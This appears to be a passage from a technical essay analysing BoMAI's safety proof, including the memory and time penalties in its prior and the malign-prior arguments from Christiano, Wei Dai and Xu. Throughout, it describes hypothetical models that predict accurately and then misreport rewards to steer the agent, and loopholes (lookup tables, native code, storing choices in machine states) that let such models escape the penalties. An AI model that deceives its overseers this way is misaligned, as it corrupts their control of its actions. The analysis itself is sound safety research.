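A lead of 20 bits limits how often one false model can mislead the agent on-policy. But BoMAI's list contains infinitely many models, and when one false model loses its lead, another may replace it. The total number of errors therefore depends on how many false models can gain the lead.

Hutter explains this with deterministic models. If the models are ranked by prior and the true one is number m, an agent that always uses the highest-ranked model consistent with the data can be wrong up to m − 1 times, because each wrong prediction rules out a model. An agent that takes a weighted vote of all the consistent models does much better, because each wrong vote rules out models holding at least half of the remaining weight. If the true model's prior is w, the vote can be wrong at most log₂(1/w) times.

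Poland and Hutter (2004), in *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction*, give an example that shows how large the difference can be. Minimum description length (MDL) means choosing the model that gives the shortest combined description of itself and the data. If description lengths match the prior, this is the MAP model. The true sequence is an endless run of 1s. Each false model predicts 1s up to its own switching point and 0s from then on, and at every step exactly one surviving false model switches to predicting 0.

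Suppose there are 999 such false models and one true one, with nearly equal priors that are slightly higher for models that switch earlier. An agent that uses the MAP model always uses the one that will fail next, so it is wrong 999 times. The weighted vote is right until only two models remain, so it is wrong at most once.

These become malign models if each of the 999 is accurate about everything until one episode, different for each model, when it reports a reward of 1 for D. The MAP agent could take D in 999 episodes, each time because a different model reported that reward. A planner that averaged all 1,000 models would at first expect about 0.3007 from D, far below the mentor's 0.6, and would not take D until only two of the models remained.

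The gap persists when the models' predictions are probabilistic. For predictions h steps ahead, Hutter adds up the expected distance between the predicted and true probabilities over all time. The total is at most 21 · h · 2ᴷ for the MAP model, where K is the true model's description length in bits, and at most h · ln(1/w) for the Bayes mixture. With K = 20 and w = 2⁻²⁰, the bounds are about 22 million times h and 14 times h. The factor h matters for BoMAI because BoMAI selects a model only at the start of an episode, so a bad model can steer it until the episode ends.

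These are worst-case bounds, and the MAP model often does much better. Poland and Hutter note that with independent, identically distributed data and a reasonable prior, MAP prediction can behave much like the mixture. But their example shows that, up to a constant factor, no smaller bound holds in general. BoMAI relies on a single model, a practice Poland and Hutter call "omnipresent in machine learning". For example, training a neural network with a penalty against overfitting, and then predicting with that network alone, approximates finding and using the MAP model.

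Both bounds also assume that the true model is on the list. *MDL Convergence Speed for Bernoulli Sequences* cites a demonstration that, without this assumption, either method may fail very badly. Neither bound covers untried actions. If most of the posterior weight is on models that predict a reward of 0 for A, the mixture's prediction for A will also be low, and an agent that plans with the mixture may never find out what A earns.

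### Harm before the limit

Theorem 4 implies that, for any margin, the agent's expected reward falls short of the mentor's by more than that margin in only finitely many episodes. The number of such episodes can be arbitrarily large, and they need not come early.

In an example from Hutter, one model predicts 1s forever, while the true model predicts n 1s followed by 0s. If the false model has the higher prior, the data take n steps to expose it, and n can be any number. Similarly, a malign model's lead over the honest one shrinks only when the malign model makes false predictions on-policy. If it starts 20 bits ahead and the two predict equally well for a million episodes, it is still 20 bits ahead. Because both models have the same record, a long run of accurate predictions is weak evidence that the next one will be accurate.

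If one episode is enough to bring about the outcome a model favours, the model can predict with certainty that D will earn a reward of 1, and the agent will take D. The actual reward of 0.3 then reduces the model's posterior to zero, but D's consequences have already begun. For a single episode, the model can also promote any action, even one that earns 0, rather than only actions that beat the mentor's best. It only has to rank first when that episode begins, and doesn't need a lead of 20 bits.

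This matters most if the damage is permanent. Hutter's example of an irreversible event is one second of inattention in a car. Christiano raised the problem in the forum. He said that asymptotic safety was easier than Cohen made it sound, under the implicit assumption that "nothing goes irreversibly wrong at any finite time". With that assumption, a designer can let the agent make mistakes and wait for the data to correct them.

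The reward guarantee would still hold after a permanent loss, because Theorem 4 compares what the agent and the mentor can expect to earn *from the present history onwards*. Suppose D leads to an event outside the room that fixes every later reward at 0. From then on, both the agent and the mentor can expect 0, so the agent is doing as well as the mentor. The MAP model's predictions can also be perfectly accurate, because a reward of 0 is easy to predict.

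Cohen considered having the mentor choose every action for the first E episodes, so that the agent would learn a good deal before taking control. In the version of the proof under discussion, this could ensure that the agent's model was benign in the technical sense at that point. A risky period could still follow, because the model's predictions about the agent's own plans can be tested against data only once the agent starts carrying them out. Cohen noted that a larger E also delays the point at which those predictions become accurate.

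He thought that an agent in this period, like a self-driving car, would be dangerous only if it were confused, and he couldn't think of a plausible MAP model that would be dangerous then. He put little weight on this because it had taken him months to notice the model that equates reward with the number in the computer's memory. A model that overstates D once would be dangerous in just this period if its prior were high enough.

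Cohen and colleagues acknowledge in the published paper that their claims about what happens before the limit are only informal. They expect the agent to learn early on that opening the door ends its rewards, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. If so, the agent would have little reason to seek power outside the room, even in its early episodes. But a malign model could still misreport rewards inside the room, because it can steer an agent that has no goals outside it.

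Christiano argued that the safety theorem could rest on trial and error alone, because bad models lose probability each time they cause trouble on-policy, until the trouble stops. Cohen replied that he had wanted a proof that did not require dangerous behaviour in the meantime. He therefore tried to design a prior that would penalise the computation such models need, so that they would never rank first.

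## Whether penalties on computation rule the model out

Cohen designed his penalties to rule out a model in which BoMAI's reward is the number in the computer's memory. Whether they also rule out the malign model, which misreports rewards, depends on how much computation that model needs and which computation the prior penalizes.

### The memory-reading model

Suppose each episode has one action. An operator-based model outputs the reward the operator types, while a memory-reading model outputs the number the computer's memory cell will hold after the operator leaves.

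Now suppose a certain message would trick the operator into starting a process after he leaves that overwrites the cell with a 1. He would rate that message 0.2 and an honest answer 0.9. BoMAI gives the honest answer if it uses the operator-based model, but if it uses the memory-reading model, it expects a reward of 1 from the message and sends it.

Cohen and colleagues draw an informal lesson from such models. A diagram of the real setup may show that the agent gains nothing from outside events, but the agent plans with a learned model, which may not match the diagram.

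The data cannot distinguish the two models until somebody tampers with the cell, so Cohen relied on the prior. The memory-reading model needs more computation, because it must track events outside the room before it can output a reward. A prior that penalizes this computation would rank it lower. Christiano was not convinced that this was enough, and said in the discussion of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* that many other things similar to memory could cause trouble.

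### The 2019 penalty on time

The early 2019 prior penalized computation time. Each machine had a step limit, and each additional step in that limit multiplied the machine's prior by a factor β < 1. A machine halted when it reached its limit, so a slow model either started with a low prior or eventually stopped making predictions.

Penalizing computation time does not obviously distinguish the honest model from the memory-reading model, because the honest model must also simulate the outside world, where events between episodes affect the next episode. Cohen's setup therefore included an antechamber that could give the departing operator retrograde amnesia. Events could continue in two ways, depending on whether he forgot the episode, and an honest model could wait to read a random action before simulating what came next. The memory-reading model could not, because it needed the cell's later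 contents to output a reward during the episode. It would sometimes simulate the wrong continuation and then have to simulate the right one too.

The *useless-computation assumption* was roughly that this extra work is wasted, so a faster model can make the same on-policy predictions without it. David Krueger won one of the prizes for a comment that questioned this. He argued that the operator thinks about what he will do after he leaves, so simulating the future might help a model predict his behavior in the room. Cohen answered that an exact model could simulate the operator's thoughts directly, and that his argument required only that the wrong continuation not be *perfectly* useful.

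He wanted to derive the assumption from a general principle, that the fastest way to simulate one possible future does not include simulating an incompatible one, but he could not formalise the principle. Another participant doubted that the principle always holds and imagined a fractal world in which every detail of one possible future reappears somewhere inside another. The example is contrived, but it suggests that whether the assumption holds depends partly on physics.

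Christiano found a more serious problem. He supposed that an accurate simulation of one episode takes at least 10¹⁵ steps and that β is below 0.999. The penalty would then divide the honest model's prior by at least e to the power of 10¹². But a rival model could use the same physics to compute in advance its predictions for every possible sequence of actions and observations in the first N episodes, and store them in a table. It would be fast during the episodes because it would only look up answers. Cohen's prior penalized the machine's running time but not the running time of the program that wrote the machine's description. The only penalty for the table was therefore the few extra bits needed to specify it.

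The table loses its advantage only when specifying a large enough N takes about 10¹² bits. Christiano estimates that this happens once N exceeds BB(10¹²). BB is the busy beaver function, roughly the largest number that a program of a given length can output before halting, and it grows faster than any computable function. The penalty would therefore have had no effect for any realistic number of episodes. Cohen conceded this and suggested penalizing the writing program's computation time as well. Without that change, the malign model could also have ranked the actions' consequences in advance with no penalty for the time.

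### The 2020 penalty on memory

The published prior charges for memory instead, and the setup no longer needs the amnesia. Cohen and colleagues give each machine two working tapes, a short one with ℓ cells and an unlimited one. The machine alternates between two phases:

1. During an episode, it reads actions and outputs observations and rewards. It cannot move along the unlimited tape, so it must do its work on the short one.
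2. Between episodes, it can use the unlimited tape freely but cannot output anything. This phase ends when it reads the next action.

A model's prior is proportional to β^ℓ, where β is again between 0 and 1 and ℓ is the number of cells on the short tape. The prior also depends on which machine computes the model. With β = 1/2, ten extra cells divide the prior by 1,024. The prior does not penalize memory used between episodes or computation time in either phase.

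This penalty is meant to favour models that treat the outside world as frozen during an episode. The room can be in only finitely many states, so a finite short tape is enough to simulate it. An honest model can wait until the episode ends to update the outside world, using the unlimited tape. The memory-reading model needs outside events to produce its rewards, so it must simulate both the room and the relevant part of the outside world on the short tape.

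### Benign models and the safety theorem

A world model only outputs numbers, so Cohen and colleagues need to connect those numbers to real events before they can define "benign". They do this with three definitions:

- A *real-world feature* is a function that gives a number between 0 and 1 for states of the world. It may be undefined for some states, but it must have a value at least once between any two consecutive actions.
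- A world model *models* a feature if, for every possible sequence of actions, its rewards have the same probabilities as the feature would have in the real world.
- A world model is *benign* if it models some feature whose value in an episode is not causally descended from outside-world features that are themselves causally descended from that episode's actions.

The number the operator types is such a feature, so a model that predicts it correctly for every action is benign. The definition is meant to exclude a model whose reward is what the memory cell later contains, because the agent's actions can affect that through events outside the room.

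The *Space Requirements Assumption* replaced the useless-computation assumption. Let μ be a perfectly accurate world model. A model is ε-accurate on-policy if, under the agent's policy, it gives every future event a probability within ε of the true one. The assumption is that, for small enough ε, every model that is ε-accurate on-policy but not benign uses more memory during episodes than μ does.

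**Lemma 1** concerns memory alone. As β approaches 0, the probability approaches 1 that, from some episode onwards, the MAP model never uses more memory than μ. To prove this, Cohen and colleagues combine all the models that use more memory than μ into one weighted average, ρ. If the MAP model is one of them, ρ's posterior is at least as high as μ's, because ρ has the weight of all of them, including the MAP model.

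By Hutter's bound on how well a false model can predict by chance, the probability that ρ's predictions beat μ's by a factor of c infinitely often is at most 1/c. Every model in ρ has at least one more cell than μ, so a small enough β makes μ's prior more than c times ρ's. The probability that ρ ranks above μ infinitely often is then at most 1/c, which the designer can make as small as they like by choosing a larger c and a small enough β to match.

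β may have to be very small. Suppose that, among machines with a given tape length, μ's machine has one millionth of the prior, and the designer accepts a 1 per cent chance of failure. By the argument above, β must then be about 10⁻⁸, so each extra cell lowers a model's log prior by about 27 bits. A model with 1,000 fewer cells than μ, on an equally weighted machine, starts with a log prior about 27,000 bits higher, and BoMAI may plan with such undersized models for a long time. The designer also doesn't know μ's prior, so he can't calculate how small β needs to be.

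**Theorem 5** is the safety result. As β approaches 0, the probability that the MAP model is eventually benign, and stays benign, approaches 1. The proof needs three facts:

1. With probability 1, the MAP model eventually becomes ε-accurate on-policy and stays so. This is Hutter's convergence theorem.
2. With probability 1, any model that is ε-accurate on-policy but not benign uses more memory than μ. This is the Space Requirements Assumption.
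3. With a probability that approaches 1, the MAP model eventually uses no more memory than μ. This is Lemma 1.

Suppose all three hold, and the MAP model is not benign in some sufficiently late episode. It is accurate by then, so it must use more memory than μ, which contradicts Lemma 1. The MAP model must therefore be benign from some episode onwards. The proof is short because most of the result follows directly from the assumption.

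### The evidence on memory

Cohen and colleagues tested a simplified version of the assumption, that modelling a larger environment takes more memory. They used the leaderboard from 3 September 2019 for OpenAI Gym, a collection of standard tasks for reinforcement learners. For each environment, they selected the neural-network agent with the smallest memory among those that scored above the median. They measured memory by the width of the widest hidden layer, and the environment's size by the number of dimensions in its state. They excluded environments in which the agent sees raw pixels.

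| Environment | State dimensions | Width of widest layer |
|---|---|---|
| MountainCarContinuous | 2 | 20 |
| Pendulum | 3 | 8 |
| Cartpole | 4 | 24 |
| Acrobot | 6 | 64 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 64 |
| LunarLanderContinuous | 8 | 128 |
| Walker2d | 11 | 64 |
| Ant | 11 | 110 |
| BipedalWalker | 24 | 400 |
| BipedalWalkerHardcore | 24 | 1,600 |

The trend is clear, with a rank correlation of about 0.9. But size isn't the only factor, since the two BipedalWalker environments have the same number of dimensions and the network for the harder one is four times as wide.

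This is weak evidence for the assumption. These networks choose actions and need not contain a model of the environment. Their widths depend on what their programmers happened to try, so a narrower network might have done as well. The environments are also of different kinds, whereas the assumption is about a room and the same room plus part of the outside world. Cohen and colleagues say that they "certainly do not claim to settle the matter". They propose testing environments that strictly contain other environments, but found no existing data on this.

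The evidence is even less relevant to the malign model. The leaderboard ranks agents by the reward they collect, so it contains no information about how much memory an agent could save by being wrong about actions it never takes.

### The argument about pruning

The commenter who described the malign model raised this possibility in 2019, when the prior still penalised computation time. The commenter agreed that the malign model does some useless computation when it simulates the outside world, but argued that an honest model must work out the observation and reward for every action, while the malign model can reject many untried actions at once and output a blank observation and a reward of 0. General intelligence might let it recognise quickly which actions do not serve its goals. On this view, the prior could favour a model with goals because its goals help it rule out actions quickly.

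Cohen replied that the prior penalises only on-policy computation time. In the seven-action example, the malign model saves time on A and B, but the agent takes C. For C, the malign model has to do everything an honest model does and also establish that C is its favoured action, so it is slower where the penalty applies. This is a good answer to the commenter's version of the pruning argument, except for the loophole that let a model do its computation in advance.

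Cohen also replied that the useless-computation assumption rules out a model that chooses its favoured action based on effects outside the room, and that any other version of the model is benign.

The commenter had doubted that any of the theoretical arguments ruled out the model, because its false reports are all zeros. The commenter later withdrew that objection, but accepted only that the *non-benign* versions belong with the memory-reading models. The proof does not exclude the benign versions.

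### Testing the dilemma on the 2020 definitions

The exchange predates the memory penalty, and neither the paper nor the journal version discusses the malign model. The analysis below is new and applies the published definitions to that model.

The first case is a model that understates the rewards for a fixed list of actions. It outputs 0 for A and B and the true reward for everything else. For every sequence of actions, its rewards match a feature that equals 0 when the screen shows A or B and otherwise equals the number the operator types. This feature depends only on things inside the room, so the model technically meets the definition of benign even though it steers the agent to C.

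The malign model can respond to events, which a fixed list cannot, by choosing its favoured action between episodes, when memory use is not penalised. It can simulate every possible action and its consequences on the unlimited tape, choose one, and write it on the short tape. During the episode, it only has to compare each proposed action with the stored one, recognise the actions the mentor might take, and simulate the room as an honest model would.

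Cohen's dilemma classes this model as non-benign because it chooses by effects outside the room, but the definition seems to class it as benign. The favourite is settled before the episode begins, so it can depend on the earlier state of the world but not on anything that this episode's actions cause. The model has predicted what A would do to the outside world, but a prediction made beforehand is not an effect of taking A. A feature that equals the typed number for the mentor's actions and the stored favourite, and 0 otherwise, therefore meets the condition. Cohen's classification fits the purpose of the definition better than its wording.

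The wording may even allow the memory-reading model. Suppose the world is deterministic and each episode has one action. While the door is still shut, the present state of the world already determines what the cell will hold tomorrow. Tomorrow's cell contents are therefore a function of the present state, which makes them a real-world feature by the definition, and they have a value before the action has affected anything outside. Cohen and colleagues presumably intend a narrower set of features. They acknowledge that making the definitions mathematically precise would be an enormous project, but they only need it to be possible in principle.

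A narrower definition could class all of these models as non-benign. Cohen and colleagues seem to favour this in the journal version, which adds that a non-benign model may not model anything recognisable. But under that definition the Space Requirements Assumption has to cover many more models, including some that make mistakes about untried actions only to save space.

Suppose we remove a few cells from the short tape that μ's program uses. If a calculation needs the missing cells, the tape head stays at the end of the tape, and the output may be wrong. If only A needs them, the shortened model is perfectly accurate for every action that anyone takes, and it uses less memory than μ. The assumption is false if this model counts as non-benign, and if it counts as benign, Theorem 5 permits a MAP model that is wrong about A.

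This also weakens Cohen's reply about pruning. The 2020 prior penalizes the length of the short tape, whether or not anyone takes the action that needs the last few cells. A model that is wrong about untried actions can therefore use less memory and be penalized less. The saving may be small, though, because simulating the room might take about the same memory whatever text appears on the screen.

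### What a favoured action costs

The malign model also has to store its choice during the episode, which takes memory that an honest model doesn't need. A favourite 100-character text, drawn from 27 possible characters, takes about 476 cells.

The model can use less storage by sorting all possible texts into 2,048 groups by a fixed rule and storing only the number of one group, which takes 11 cells. During the episode, it reports true rewards for the mentor's actions and for texts in that group, and 0 for the rest. The planner then takes the best text in the group if it beats the mentor's best. Between episodes, the model can work out which text would win in each group and select the group whose winner has the consequences it ranks highest. If it cannot predict what the operator will ask, it can store a group number for each likely question, so 20 questions would take 220 cells.

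In the 2020 version, the model could avoid even this penalty. A Turing machine can also store information in its internal state, and the β penalty doesn't depend on the number of states. A machine with 2,048 copies of its episode program could record the group number by which copy it runs. More generally, a machine with enough states could do without the short tape. Even the memory-reading model could then have ℓ = 0, and the Space Requirements Assumption would fail.

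The journal version closes this loophole. Cohen and colleagues define a model's space as ℓ + log₂ S, where S is the number of states, so multiplying the number of states by 2,048 adds as much space as 11 extra cells. Their new prior also divides by the number of machines with S states, which grows exponentially with S. The prior therefore usually penalizes storing information in the states much more than storing it on the tape.

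With β = 10⁻⁸, the penalty for 11 cells is about 290 bits. If an honest model were identical to the malign one except for having no favourite, the malign model would start at least that far behind and could never catch up by predicting accurately. So the memory penalty counts against the malign model, even if Theorem 5 does not exclude it.

The penalty also favours other undesirable models. A model that reported 0 for everything outside the mentor's range would need no group number, and pruning could save it at least as much memory as it saves the malign model. If this model ranked first, BoMAI would never do better than the mentor's best action. Theorem 4 would still hold, but BoMAI would not be the "vastly superhuman" agent its designers expect.

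The 290-bit handicap assumes that both models use the same number of cells to simulate the room. If the malign model simulated the room with 12 fewer cells, that would more than offset the 11 it uses to make its choice, unless an honest model used the same trick. A longer program would also lower its prior weight, so the outcome depends on whether a program that reasons about goals can be short enough and use few enough cells to outweigh every honest model that predicts as well.

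## Whether a reasoner with goals could be the most probable program

The malign model has to encode a ranking of outcomes in the outside world, which seems to add bits without improving its predictions. A program can predict every reward in the seven-action example without ranking C's consequences above B's. If each extra bit halves a program's prior, an equally accurate program without the ranking should be more probable.

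Christiano gave a reason to doubt this in 2016. He argued that nobody has to write the preferences into the program, because a very short program can simulate a world in which creatures with preferences evolve. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, worked out the argument in more detail and answered some objections. Both consider a universal prior that weights programs by length alone. In the 2019 discussion of BoMAI, Christiano and Wei Dai argued that much the same thing could happen under Cohen's prior, which penalised running time, though Cohen thought it probably would not.

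### Goals from a short program

The argument goes as follows.

1. A program simulates a world with simple laws. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to how many of their neighbours are on.
2. The simulation runs for an enormous time, which costs nothing under a prior that counts only length. Life evolves somewhere in it, then intelligent life, which spreads and takes control of its surroundings.
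3. A fixed rule turns part of this world into the program's output, for instance by reading one particular cell at regular intervals.
4. The inhabitants discover that their physics is very simple. They infer that anyone who uses the universal prior gives noticeable weight to a program that contains them.
5. They work out what sorts of people use the prior for important decisions and simulate those people's worlds. They can't tell which user will receive their output, so they choose one at random and set the output cell to match the data that user would see.
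6. If they happen to choose a real user, the program predicts that user's data well and its posterior rises.
7. When the user faces a decision that the inhabitants care about, they output whatever prediction will bring about the result they prefer.

With BoMAI, the inhabitants can carry out step 7 without making a prediction that fails. BoMAI's models read the proposed action from a tape, so the inhabitants can see which action the planner is considering and misreport only the rewards of A and B.

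A program can be the shortest even if it works in a roundabout way, as predicting a keyboard by way of an alien civilisation seems to. Xu illustrates this with an invented programming language in which the programmer must type every letter of code ten times, but text inside quotation marks only once. Written directly, a program of 1,000 letters would take 10,000 keystrokes. But the language has a command, exec, that runs quoted text as ordinary code. Typing exec takes 40 keystrokes, and the quoted program takes only 1,000 more. Nearly every program of any substantial length is shortest in this form, which loses any safety feature specific to the repeated-letter language.

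Xu then compares four programs that predict what a person will type next. The first simulates the person and the room, the second simulates the Earth, the third simulates the whole universe from its beginning, and the fourth simulates a different universe whose inhabitants simulate ours. The starting state of the universe is probably easier to describe than the present state of the Earth. But the third program must also find one keyboard in the universe it simulates, which could take a great many bits. In the fourth program, the inhabitants of the other universe find the keyboard.

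### Counting the bits

Such a world might have a short description. Programmers who compete to write the shortest code have written the Game of Life in 6 bytes in one language. Xu adds 8 bytes for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and 2 bytes for the rule that reads a cell, for a total of 16 bytes, or 128 bits. The 8 bytes are a guess, and Xu allows a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes for the whole description.

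Xu compares this with the information in the user's data. By the time anyone uses the universal prior to make an important decision, their data show that they live in a universe with observers and use one particular version of the prior. Xu estimates this information at a megabyte or more, so 16 bytes are trivial by comparison.

That comparison is too favorable to the inhabitants, because their output has to match the megabyte too. For a rough count of both sides, suppose an honest program needs P bits to specify the user's world and L bits to specify which events in it are the user's data. The inhabitants' program needs W bits for their own world and its output rule. If they choose among users' worlds in proportion to the same prior, they also need P bits to pick out the right world. But they need only L − S bits to pick out the right data, because they consider only data that somebody uses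 for an important decision. The honest program's total is P + L and theirs is W + P + L − S, so theirs is more probable if S is greater than W.

Xu's figures give part of S. Xu supposes that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a version of the prior that makes the inhabitants' own world short to describe, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Ignoring all other universes saves the inhabitants 20 to 30 bits, and ignoring all other decisions saves another 10, which together is less than the 128 bits they used. But most rules for reading data out of a universe land on empty space or the inside of a star, and the inhabitants can ignore those too. If one rule in 10²⁰ lands on data that anybody uses, S grows by about 66 bits and the honest program is still more probable. If it is one in 10⁵⁰, S grows by about 166 bits and the inhabitants' program becomes more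 probable.

So the result depends on a quantity that is very hard to estimate. One commenter on Xu's essay asked for at least rough numbers, such as how many of these civilisations and how many users there are among programs of a given length. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher who reviewed the essay, was much more confident that the inhabitants have the advantage. She argues that an honest hypothesis about an agent's own inputs needs a "bridge rule" to connect the laws of physics to those inputs. The inhabitants' program is penalised less for this rule, and she thinks the difference is astronomical. She expects this to affect any powerful agent whose hypotheses refer directly to its own actions and observations, as BoMAI's do, whatever the agent's exact prior.

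Cohen had suggested a way for an honest program to make the same saving. If concentrating on data that matter to somebody helps, a program could apply that rule directly, without simulating any inhabitants. He expected the rule to be elegant and therefore short. The inhabitants' program would then be longer by the bits needed to produce creatures with the right goals. Christiano did not see why the rule would be shorter than the simplest physics that gives rise to life. The rule would have to define an important decision and a user of this particular prior, and neither looks easy to do in a few bytes. I know of no such definition in the 2019 exchange.

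### Short reasoners and long predictors

BoMAI's first prior penalised programs for running time as well as length. In the discussion of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Wei Dai raised an objection to this prior that won $120, the largest of Cohen's prizes. He argued that an exact model of the world would have a tiny prior probability, because simulating quantum mechanics exactly on an ordinary computer seems to take time that grows exponentially with the size of the system. BoMAI would therefore plan with some faster approximation for a very long time. Wei Dai suggested that this approximation might be his simulated alien superintelligence, which would invent its own algorithms for predicting the operator.

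Cohen asked him to compare two programs. Algorithm A is whatever method the aliens use to predict the operator. Algorithm B simulates the aliens, who decide to run A, run it, and at some point betray the user. B does everything A does and more, so it is slower and should be less probable than A.

Wei Dai replied that B could still be shorter. A fast and accurate method for predicting a human might take a huge number of bits to write down, while describing an alien with a reason to invent the method might take few. He gave the example of a robot stranded on a planet without technology. One program that would get it to another star is a list of solutions to every engineering problem on the way. A general intelligence with some goal that requires space travel would probably be much shorter, because it could find the solutions as it went.

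Christiano made the argument by comparing program lengths. Suppose the laws of physics take n bits to specify, and a good fast approximation takes N bits, where N is much larger than n. A program that contains the approximation needs N bits, but one that contains reasoners can start with n bits of physics and let the reasoners deduce the approximation. If n is 1,000 and N is 100,000, the program that contains the approximation is 99,000 bits longer, and only a heavy penalty on running time could offset that difference.

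Cohen bet that good approximations have short mathematical descriptions. He also argued more generally that if "do science" is such a short strategy, the prior contains it without the aliens. A program that does science and reports the results is shorter than one that does the same for a while and then betrays the user. Christiano had already granted that the prior contains a program of about n bits, plus a constant, that does science, but he thought the programs that did this best would have goals.

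Xu lists Cohen's reply among the objections to the universal-prior argument and answers that the betrayal adds no bits to the program. The program doesn't need an instruction to "predict well, then betray", because its inhabitants' goals and knowledge of the situation lead them to predict accurately at first and falsely later. This answer works for goals that evolve, but it doesn't show that a program with goals is the shortest one that can do science. A goal-free program might do science equally well and be shorter, in which case Cohen would be right.

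Christiano challenged Cohen to name one. Cohen first suggested a brute-force definition, which takes an exact model of physics that needs k steps and uses the best approximation that needs only log k. The definition adds only a constant number of bits to the exact model, but finding the approximation means trying a vast number of programs, which a penalty on time would rule out. Cohen needed an efficient search procedure that would beat every reasoner with goals on length or speed. He thought powerful heuristic search might qualify, because the algorithms people have found most useful tend to be short. He did not have a fully specified algorithm, and Christiano did not prove that none exists.

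The same disagreement came up six years later in the comments on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*. One commenter argued that a general-purpose predictor that finds and runs some other program is almost never the shortest way to implement that program. Another replied that a moderately complex world can easily take longer to describe than many kinds of general-purpose predictor. This is the same comparison Christiano made between n and N.

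### Slow thinkers and native code

Simulating evolution takes a long time, and so does running a computer inside a simulated world. Cohen was 75 per cent confident that simulating a universe with life in it causes an egregious slowdown, and 97 per cent confident that running an algorithm on a virtual machine takes at least twice as long as running it directly. Wei Dai replied that the leading program need not contain evolution, since it could be a general intelligence written directly as code. Cohen thought that generality also slows a program down, because a machine that can run any algorithm runs each one more slowly than a machine built for it.

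Christiano did not accept this. Every program runs on some underlying machine, he pointed out, and a simulated physics could contain a flaw, like a software bug, that lets the inhabitants write code for that machine and pass control to that code. The flaw would add very little to the program's length. The inhabitants could then run their prediction algorithm as *native code*, which the machine executes directly, with no slowdown from the simulation. He agreed that a penalty on running time probably rules out whole alien civilisations, but he and Wei Dai thought it would not rule out simpler scientists.

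Wei Dai then noticed a difficulty with the native-code argument. A programming language such as C may have no command that runs a piece of text as a new C program at full speed. Cohen explained that BoMAI's models have the same limitation. Each is a Turing machine with a fixed table of rules, so if the reasoners in it invent a new algorithm, the existing rules have to interpret that algorithm step by step.

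A table could still include the most heavily used parts of the predictor from the start. Cohen answered that each such part makes the table longer, and that with all of them built in, the machine is "predict accurately" plus a betrayal, which is longer than "predict accurately" alone. The reply to Cohen was that building in only the innermost part of a single loop would give nearly all the savings.

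Suppose the loop takes 99.9 per cent of the predictor's time on a purpose-built machine, and only the rest runs ten times slower. The predictor then takes 0.999 + 0.01 = 1.009 times as long, a delay of 0.9 per cent. If an accurate simulation of one episode takes 10¹⁵ steps, as Christiano estimates, the delay is 9 × 10¹² steps.

At β = 0.999, the penalty is about 0.0014 bits per step, which adds up to about 13 billion bits for the delay. No plausible saving in program length would make up for that. But the penalty for the accurate simulation is then more than a trillion bits, so BoMAI would have to collect an enormous amount of data before using it. If β is so close to 1 that the penalty for the accurate simulation is only 1,000 bits, the penalty for the delay is 9 bits, and a reasoner whose program is 10 bits shorter than the accurate one is more probable.

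Wei Dai worried about this trade-off because a very steep penalty makes the leading model one that copies random bits to its output. BoMAI gets smarter as the penalty eases, but he knew of no argument that it would become useful before a malign model became the leading one. Finding the right β by trial and error would not be safe. Cohen suggested starting with a steep penalty and easing it gradually, though this still requires knowing where to stop. He also pointed out that the penalty on time has to outweigh only the advantage in length that a malign model might have over an equally accurate honest one, not accuracy itself. Wei Dai doubted that such informal reasoning could support trustworthy conclusions and asked for the actual mathematics.

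Much of this argument is irrelevant to BoMAI because the 2020 prior doesn't penalise a slow civilisation for thinking between episodes.

### The lookup table and the one-in-five concession

The 2019 penalty also had the gap Christiano had found. It did not cover the time a program spent working out its answers in advance and storing them in a lookup table.

This loophole gave the inhabitants of a simulated world enough time to evolve, study the user and choose their false reports before the machine with the table ran. Christiano thought reasoners with goals would probably dominate the prior at some stage, because the penalty would take effect only long after the agent had become extremely capable.

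Cohen put the chance of this at "maybe 1⁄5". His estimate was that low because he still found another of the proof's assumptions fairly plausible, the Natural Prior Assumption, which is roughly that contrived models take longer to describe than natural ones. But he considered one in five very high for a safety argument and conceded the point.

His remedy was to penalise the writing program's time too. If s is the description of a machine, its new weight would be

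Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)) · β^(c · T(p))

where the sum runs over every program p that writes s, ℓ(p) is the program's length in bits, T(p) is its running time, and c is a constant. To make this concrete, he suggested β = 0.9 and c = 1/20. Each step of writing then costs about 0.0076 bits, so a program that spends 10¹⁵ steps on its table loses 7.6 trillion bits. That would close the loophole for any table that takes so long to compute.

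A program might need a much smaller table if it could predict which actions BoMAI would take. Christiano pointed out that the table would still have to cover the random parts of the observations, and 100 unpredictable bits have 2¹⁰⁰ possible values. Cohen welcomed this point but didn't want a safety argument that would fail if the world were deterministic.

By the end of May 2019 he had already replaced this formula with a count of a machine's states. He attributed the change to Christiano's point that the original prior behaved strangely at finite times.

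### One winner or a coalition

Cohen was optimistic partly because BoMAI uses a single model, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) one. Christiano had originally been thinking of a Bayes mixture, in which many malign programs can add their weights together. Cohen was willing to bet that malign programs with a combined tenth, or even a fiftieth, of the posterior could take over the world through a mixture. With a MAP model, a single malign program has to have more posterior weight than every other program.

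Suppose an honest model has a posterior of 0.04, and 960 malign models have 0.001 each. Together the malign models make up 96 per cent of the mixture. If they all favour the same action, an agent that plans with the mixture will probably take it. BoMAI plans with only the honest model, so the malign models have no influence.

Christiano doubted that this would usually help. He suggested that taking the MAP model is basically equivalent to drawing a model at random from the prior, because the MAP model is whichever program happens to be slightly more compressible than the rest. If nine out of ten sufficiently accurate programs are malign at every length, then malign programs make up 90 per cent of the mixture, and the shortest accurate program also has a 90 per cent chance of being malign.

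In the example that favours Cohen, the malign weight is spread over many programs that are each longer than the best honest one. In the example that favours Christiano, malign and honest programs have similar lengths, and which one ranks first is a matter of chance. The malign programs' total share of the posterior is therefore not enough to tell whether BoMAI is safe from them.

A malign model can also do more harm when the agent plans with one model instead of a mixture. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so models that together hold 2 per cent of the posterior can change a mixture's predicted reward for an action by at most 0.02 per timestep. That could decide between two research proposals that the operator likes about equally, but it couldn't make an agent choose C, with a reward of 0.65, over A, with 0.9. A malign MAP model with 2 per cent of the posterior can cause either choice.

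Cohen also mentioned briefly that a single model can behave like a mixture. BoMAI's models have access to random bits, and a short machine can treat those bits as a program, run it and output the result. Its predictions are then a weighted average over all programs, so the combined weight of the malign programs can matter again. Cohen warned that a prior that favours machines with few states would give most of its weight to such universal machines, "which defeats the purpose" of using a MAP model.

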